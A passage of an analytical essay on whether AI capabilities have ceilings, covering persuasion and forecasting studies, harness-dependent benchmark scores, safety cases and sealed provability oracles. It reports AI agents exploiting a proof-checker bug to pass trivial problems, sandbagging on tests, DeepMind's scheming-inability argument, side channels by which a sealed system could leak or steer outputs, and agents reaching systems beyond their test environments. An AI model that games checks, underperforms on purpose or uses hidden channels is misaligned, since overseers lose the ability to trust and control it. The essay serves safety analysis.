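| Developers run out of good training data | Simulations, data that AI systems generate, methods that learn more from less | A ceiling for systems that need such data |
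| Money, chips and energy run short | Income from AI, more efficient computing | A limit on size, which moves with the economy |
| Today's neural networks turn out not to be enough | New methods | A ceiling for one kind of system |
| Research gets harder as a field matures | AI systems that do research | A delay |
| Systems trained on human ideas can't form new ones | Learning from raw data and experiments | A ceiling for one way of training |
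| Nobody can measure superhuman ability well enough to improve it | AI that helps people with evaluation | A delay, or a halt if no measure works |
| Governments or companies slow down on purpose | Competition between them | A limit that lasts as long as people enforce it |

They give figures for the fourth friction. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and training more researchers takes years and a lot of money. But if AI systems could do the research, and the computing power available to them, adjusted for more efficient programs, continued to grow about tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many of them after about 15 months. This would speed up only the thinking, since the artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments and factories.

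The measurement problem has already appeared on a small scale. In one case study, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. If developers had trained the system on those scores, it would have become better at cheating without improving at mathematics.

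### Delays and ceilings

We can state the difference between a delay and a ceiling precisely. Let B(T) be the highest value v(s) of any strategy that finishes within T years. A number b is a ceiling if

B(T) ≤ b for every T.

If B(T) is below b now but will eventually exceed it, the obstacle only causes a delay. For example, a shortage of particle physics data lasts until somebody builds a larger accelerator, whereas the speed of light sets a ceiling.

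If a result takes a minimum amount of time to obtain, that limits what a system can achieve before a deadline. Suppose doctors want to know whether a new treatment keeps more patients alive after five years. No system can observe five-year survival in two years. A government that plans two years ahead could safely rely on this limit if watching the patients were the only way to find out. But the system might discover a blood test that predicts five-year survival three months into treatment. The proof would then apply only to watching patients, and the government would have the same problem as the lock's owner, whose proof also left out some strategies.

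### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed testable ceilings on AI's abilities. They argued that few real tasks expose human weaknesses as much as chess does. Machines win at chess largely because they calculate fast, and most real tasks don't call for such speed. Narayanan and Kapoor think chance causes most of the remaining errors in many of these tasks, so skilled people already perform almost as well as anyone could.

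"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest.

Some arithmetic shows how their reason could be correct. Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning, given everything anyone knows, and a forecaster says 60 per cent. A common way to score her is to take the square of the difference between her forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a defeat as 0, so lower is better. If p is the true chance and q is her forecast, her average score is

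(q − p)² + p(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22.

If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a perfect forecaster would say 70 per cent and still have an average Brier score of 0.21. No forecaster can remove that error, and even unlimited intelligence would improve the score by less than 5 per cent.

But p depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose an unpublished poll has a two-in-three chance of showing that the candidate is 95 per cent likely to win, and a one-in-three chance of showing that she is 20 per cent likely to win. Before anyone sees the poll, her chance is still 70 per cent, but a perfect forecaster who had it would have an average error of 0.085. Most of the error that looked irreducible came from missing information. Chaos may make some information permanently impossible to get, but nobody knows how much of the error in political forecasts comes from this. Narayanan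 and Kapoor describe how a ceiling could exist but do not measure how far below it people are.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released as a preprint in June 2026, is the largest direct test of persuasion. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 written conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

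The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics by vote, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows how much each group shifted opinion compared with the control chat, and how much further AI shifted it.

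| Persuaders | Number | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave debaters eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. They could see which of their own conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point. Their results improved by 1 point, which could easily be chance. The best of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 4 points below the AI average.

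The AI normally replied with about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way), and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuasion was closely related to the number of claims, and less closely to the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

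In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control chat, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. When donors received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

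### How far the results contradict the prediction

AI clearly beat trained people at persuasion in these tests, but the tests didn't match the prediction in two respects. The more important is that they didn't clearly require people to act against their own interest. People lose nothing by changing their opinion of a policy in a survey, and they may care more about helping children than about keeping a few pence of an unexpected bonus. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar study, which tested whether a language model could get people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often donate voluntarily. Their objection applies even more strongly when the stake is £1.

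The other difference is that the human persuaders worked alone and without tools. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they also prevented a debater from pasting facts she had prepared. The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed, so a file of ready-made paragraphs might have removed much of it.

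However, Narayanan and Kapoor had said that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and in written persuasion it turned out to matter a great deal. They admitted they had not decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. If slow typing counts as one of those weaknesses, their prediction holds almost unchanged but is much less reassuring, because people who talk with an AI face it at its full speed.

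In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least. If all seven had reached a common ceiling, they should have scored about the same, so at least the weaker ones probably had room to improve.

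Drawing on earlier studies, Stafford argued in *Language models are persuasive* that the models are not superhuman persuaders but change the scale on which somebody can hold ordinary conversations. The tie between the slowed-down AI and the coached debaters fits this view. But even if an AI is no more persuasive than the best human, it can achieve more by talking to more people. Suppose that neither the best swindler nor any AI can persuade more than one guard in a thousand to hand over a password. At that rate, a swindler who approaches 20 guards has a 2 per cent chance of getting a password, while an AI that talks to 5,000 has a chance of more than 99 per cent.

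### Forecasting tournaments

Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction has done better so far. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, reviews results from Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems forecast the same events. The top professional forecasters scored about 36 on the Metaculus scale. The post estimates that the best AI systems with specialised forecasting software score about 31 and are improving by 0.9 points a month, which would close the gap in about six months. It reached the figure of 31 by extrapolating from May and adding an allowance for the specialised software.

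In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. A contest that short is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose the favourite in each of fifty separate elections has a 70 per cent chance of winning. One forecaster always says 70 per cent and another always says 60. Under the scoring rule above, the worse forecaster will finish ahead about 22 per cent of the time. With 500 elections, this would happen less than 1 per cent of the time.

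AI has done better in finance. Preseen's system beat every human in a Metaculus tournament with questions only about markets. The founder of another company told the blog's author that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The author believes him but doesn't think the profit proves better judgement, because an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week, which no person has time to do. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also wasn't about markets.

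By July 2026, then, AI had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on geopolitical questions but had not passed them. The prediction implies this result, but a system that was still improving would also show it at the moment it drew level. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15 per cent chance that an AI would win the summer Cup, then in progress, and a 95 per cent chance that one would win a Cup before 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, the answer should start to become clear within a year and be decisive after two.

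### Telling a ceiling from a plateau

If AI forecasts stop improving at about the level of the best human forecasters, we won't be able to tell why from their scores alone. Narayanan and Kapoor would attribute the remaining error to chance. But the systems might also have stopped there because they picked up human habits of thought from human writing, as the fifth friction in the table suggests. In that case the limit would be a plateau, and a system that learned directly from how events turned out might rise above it.

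Averaging human and AI forecasts would help show whether either has reached the limit. Suppose again that the true chance is 70 per cent, and that a person forecasts 60 per cent and an AI forecasts 80. Each has an avoidable error of 0.01, but their average is exactly right. If the average reliably scores better than either forecast alone, neither had reached the limit. If it doesn't, both may have reached it, or they may be making the same mistakes. Researchers could then give some forecasters more information and see whether their scores improve. If they do, the limit came from the available evidence, and a system with better sources could exceed it.

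Researchers can sometimes find the cause of a limit by removing it. Hackenburg and colleagues came close to this by slowing the AI down, and the result suggests that slow writing held the debaters back. Spoken conversation would be another test, because people talk at around 150 words a minute, whereas the debaters wrote about 34, and an AI can't usefully talk much faster than its listener can follow. If the amount of information explains the AI's lead, most of that lead should disappear in speech. If most of the lead remains, the AI has some other advantage that these experiments did not identify.

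## Bounding one system by tests or by restricting its outputs

A company about to release an AI system needs to know what the system could do if someone misused it or if it pursued its own goals. The company can't wait for someone to find out whether persuasion or forecasting has a limit, but it can test the system or restrict its outputs.

### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves, and scores higher for using fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two top scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, both published on the same day in September 2026. The same model got both scores, using different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves.

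In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
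| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and reasoning switched off than with maximum reasoning and without those features. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

OpenAI had found the cause in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Changing these two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher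 scores, but ARC Prize later reported a similar increase for Astra.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models under equal conditions, and 62.7 per cent is the right figure for that purpose. Many people instead compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its launch report made this comparison.

Let c stand for everything about a test apart from the model, such as the instructions, tools, memory and budget, and let P(c) be how well the model does under those conditions. If the testers try conditions c₁, then

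the highest value of P(c) over all c ≥ P(c₁).

So a test result is a lower bound. The system could do at least this well with the instructions, tools and budget it was given. Astra, for example, exceeded its 62.7 per cent result later the same day.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, 2024) gives an older example from computer security. In the first tests on one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a certain kind of software flaw. Other researchers then built better supporting software around the same model, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached the limit of what a model can do.

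This is less of a problem if the worry is misuse, because testers then need only be better than attackers at getting results from the model. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments. If the system itself might act against people's wishes, testers have to find everything it could do, including things no person would know how to ask for. It might also do badly on the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

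A high score can overstate what a system can do, because it is a lower bound only for the tasks in the test. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on real research than benchmark results suggest.

Tests can also support a statistical upper bound if the cases the system meets later resemble those in the test. A driverless car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails fewer than three times per million miles, by the same arithmetic as in a drug trial without injuries. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and point out that the bound could fail if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. The bound is even less reliable for a system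 that looks for unusual situations because they serve its goal.

### Arguing that a system cannot cause a harm

To get from test results to an upper bound, developers use an inability argument, which tries to show that a system couldn't cause some harm even with nothing to stop it. This is often part of a safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set one out for cyberattacks, roughly as follows:

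1. List the ways in which someone could use the system to cause unacceptable harm. Each entry names a kind of attacker, a kind of attack and a target.
2. For each entry, find tasks that measure the skills the attack requires.
3. Give the system good instructions, tools and extra training, and show that it still can't raise such an attacker to the level of a more skilled one.
4. Conclude that the system does not make the harm unacceptably likely.

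Unforeseen strategies threaten the first step, because if the list leaves out a method of attack, the system can fail every test and still be dangerous. Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into conventional and novel, which makes the list complete by definition, but nobody can write a test for an attack that no one has thought of. They suggest that developers watch for novel attacks after release and revise the safety case when one appears. They accept that the harm could come too quickly for this to work, and they call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases.

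One reply is that developers can start by testing whether the system can help with the easiest ways to cause harm. If it can't, it probably can't help with harder ones, assuming it finds the same things easy as people do. That assumption may not hold. GPT-5.6 Sol proved a conjecture that had defeated mathematicians for about fifty years, yet even with better settings it scored 38.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public games, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent for the average human tester.

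A stronger reply is that all the routes to a harm may share a bottleneck. Let R be the set of every possible route, including those nobody has imagined. If

every route in R requires skill q,

and the system lacks q, then every route is closed to it. This has the same form as the proof about the light-squared bishop, and the developer doesn't need a list of routes. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an indirect inability argument. The developer still has to give a reason to believe that every route needs the skill.

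Google DeepMind made an argument of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claimed that a model secretly working against the company could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of severe harm that needed no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

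CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion minimum for severe financial harm. Both cases were accidents, so they don't prove that a saboteur with no skill at concealment could do the same. But they show that one change that passes ordinary checks can cause enormous damage, and DeepMind had given little evidence that human oversight would normally prevent this. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked the two abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in real use.

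DeepMind's argument needs only one of its two inability claims to be true. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the other, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one was right. But *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on the same safety case, notes that both claims rest on the same method of testing. If a flaw in that method would make both wrong together, the chance falls to 90 per cent. The paper also warns that tools and memory might give a deployed system a capacity for stealth that the tested model lacked. It finds a strong case for dropping the inability argument and relying on other safeguards.

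### Reached, ruled out and not ruled out

Developers often compare a system's abilities with a threshold t, beyond which they promise extra precautions. Let L be the most that testers have seen the system do, and U the most that they have good reason to think it could do. There are three possible findings:

- if L ≥ t, the system has reached the threshold;
- if U < t, the developer can rule out that it has;
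- if L < t ≤ U, the developer can't rule it out.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" for cyberattacks, the top level of danger in its safety rules. On 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model. Astra need not have improved in between, because further testing can raise L without any change to the model.

Anthropic made a claim of the second kind in June. It said that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could considerably help well-resourced people who wanted to cause harm, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This judgement needs a trustworthy value for U, so it is only as reliable as the company's reasons for thinking that its tests missed nothing important.

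METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the number of hours a skilled human would need. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. If a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, testers learn that it can do at least that much but not how much more.

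METR updated its tests on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that with longer tasks in the set, Astra and other recent models could finish work that takes a person about a week.

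The models did worse when the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Like Astra's 62.7 per cent, these failures do not set an upper bound, because different tools or instructions might have helped, though nobody has yet shown that they would.

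Earlier in November, METR had published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. But the estimate alone could not show whether the company had crossed any threshold between 1.3 and 3 times.

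### A system with one digit of output

Restricting outputs is a way to lower U without knowing how capable the system is. The extreme case is the provability oracle, which Arbital exempts from its one-in-three rule about rich domains:

1. People choose a mathematical statement and write it in the formal language of set theory.
2. The system, sealed off from the world, looks for a proof and submits it to a simple checker.
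3. The checker puts out 1 if every step of the proof is valid, and otherwise 0.
4. People see that digit and nothing else. In Arbital's version, they then destroy the checker with thermite, so nobody ever reads the proof.

The oracle's digit is a single bit, which can carry one of two messages. Each further bit doubles the number of possible messages, because it can be 0 or 1 after any earlier sequence, so k bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ messages. Ten questions to the oracle can produce at most 1,024 different sets of answers. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, could carry any of 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ messages.

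Suppose people decide in advance how they will respond to each possible k-bit message from the system. The system can then bring about at most 2ᵏ different responses, however intelligent it is, and people can check that they could accept the worst of them. They don't need to foresee the system's strategy, because any strategy that works through the messages leads to one of these responses.

The checker reduces the system's choice further. It never outputs a 1 for a statement that has no proof, so the system can influence an answer only by withholding a proof. If four of the ten statements are provable, the system can produce at most 2⁴ = 16 sets of answers. A 1 is therefore far more informative than a 0, which may mean that there is no proof, that the system failed to find one, or that it withheld one.

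The number of messages doesn't measure how much each one matters. Unlike the oracle, whose 1 can't be a lie, an ordinary question-answering system could lie about which of two policies would be safer. If people followed its advice, that one bit could do as much damage as the worse policy.

The count also covers only the intended channel. If the digit can appear at any second within an hour, there are 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 possible messages, which is nearly 13 bits. People can close that gap by always releasing the answer at a fixed time, but only if they notice the gap. The machine also uses electricity and gives off heat, and its checker might have a bug. To be sure that none of this matters, people need to know about every physical effect the system could use, as with Layzell's accidental radio. Arbital leaves open whether the most confidence anyone could reasonably have in a sealed system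 under the best conditions is nearer 20 per cent or 80. In 2026 some AI agents under test reached computer systems outside the environment their testers had intended.

### What people give up

People could have learned from the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, but they could not have learned why the hypothesis is true or used the ideas in the proof for anything else.

People also have to know exactly which statement they want to prove. In Arbital's discussion of the oracle, a sceptic from MIRI says that the institute's researchers hardly ever know this in their own work on AI, and that most of the work is thinking up the right theorems. The sceptic guesses that if mathematicians had had such an oracle from the start, some fields would be decades ahead, while MIRI's would be ahead by a week or a month.

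*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* gives 20 problems related to AI alignment that an oracle could help with, starting with an encryption scheme that would resist quantum computers. But that oracle also returns a readable summary of the proof and can find an object with a given property on request. It is much more useful because it can send people many more messages.

People could get a design out of the one-digit version by asking many questions. They would ask whether any design that meets their requirements starts with the digit 1, then whether any starts with 11, and so on. A design 1,000 bits long would take at most 2,000 questions, and people would then know for certain that it met the requirements. But if many designs met them, the system could withhold proofs until people arrived at the one that best suited its own goal.

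That would be harmless if the requirements included everything people cared about, but someone who asked for a refrigerator might forget to rule out poisonous gases. Also, "This machine will cool a room" is not a statement of set theory, so somebody would have to describe the machine, the room and the weather in mathematics before the oracle could prove it.

### Guarantees about a model of the world

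Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to do just that for powerful AI systems. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Their proposal, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

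- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For example, a warehouse robot might travel at up to 2 metres per second and have brakes that, according to the world model, slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second. A robot with speed v and deceleration a stops within v²/(2a), which here is half a metre. If the controller always starts braking half a metre from a wall, the robot will never hit one. This guarantee holds for every route the robot could take, including routes nobody has foreseen.

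Now somebody spills oil, and the brakes slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.7 metres per second. As with the worn lock, the proof was valid but the model left something out, in this case the oil. The engineers could have assumed the weaker brakes from the start, which is the kind of caution Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. The robot would then have been safe on oil too, but it would have had to stay 2 metres from every wall and might have been useless in a narrow aisle.

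*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* supports this objection with the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its software had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of that risk, so perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent. Living things are much harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells.

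In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a guarantee of this kind does not solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. They say that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a plan that is safe for n steps in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least

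(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The result therefore depends heavily on ε, and an estimate of ε from ordinary experience may be far too low for a system that searches for plans.

They also argue that any system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model has to be possible. That seems right, but the model might exist only inside the system, in a form that people can't check. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, though doing so doesn't make the assumptions more likely to be true.

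The case for guarantees is strongest when they are narrow. A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* objects that the post attacks the idea of simulating whole human bodies, when the actual proposals include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers can design such a machine to be easy to verify. But the guarantee would cover only the pathogens somebody had specified, just as an inability argument covers only the attacks on its list.

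More ambitious guarantees may also be too hard to compute. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem a system faces in checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. This too is a worst-case result, so a designer may be able to avoid the hard cases.

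Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could write a good enough world model by hand for something as complicated as an economy. They suggest that AI systems could write it and that human experts could then audit it. But experts who checked every equation could still miss an effect that the model left out.
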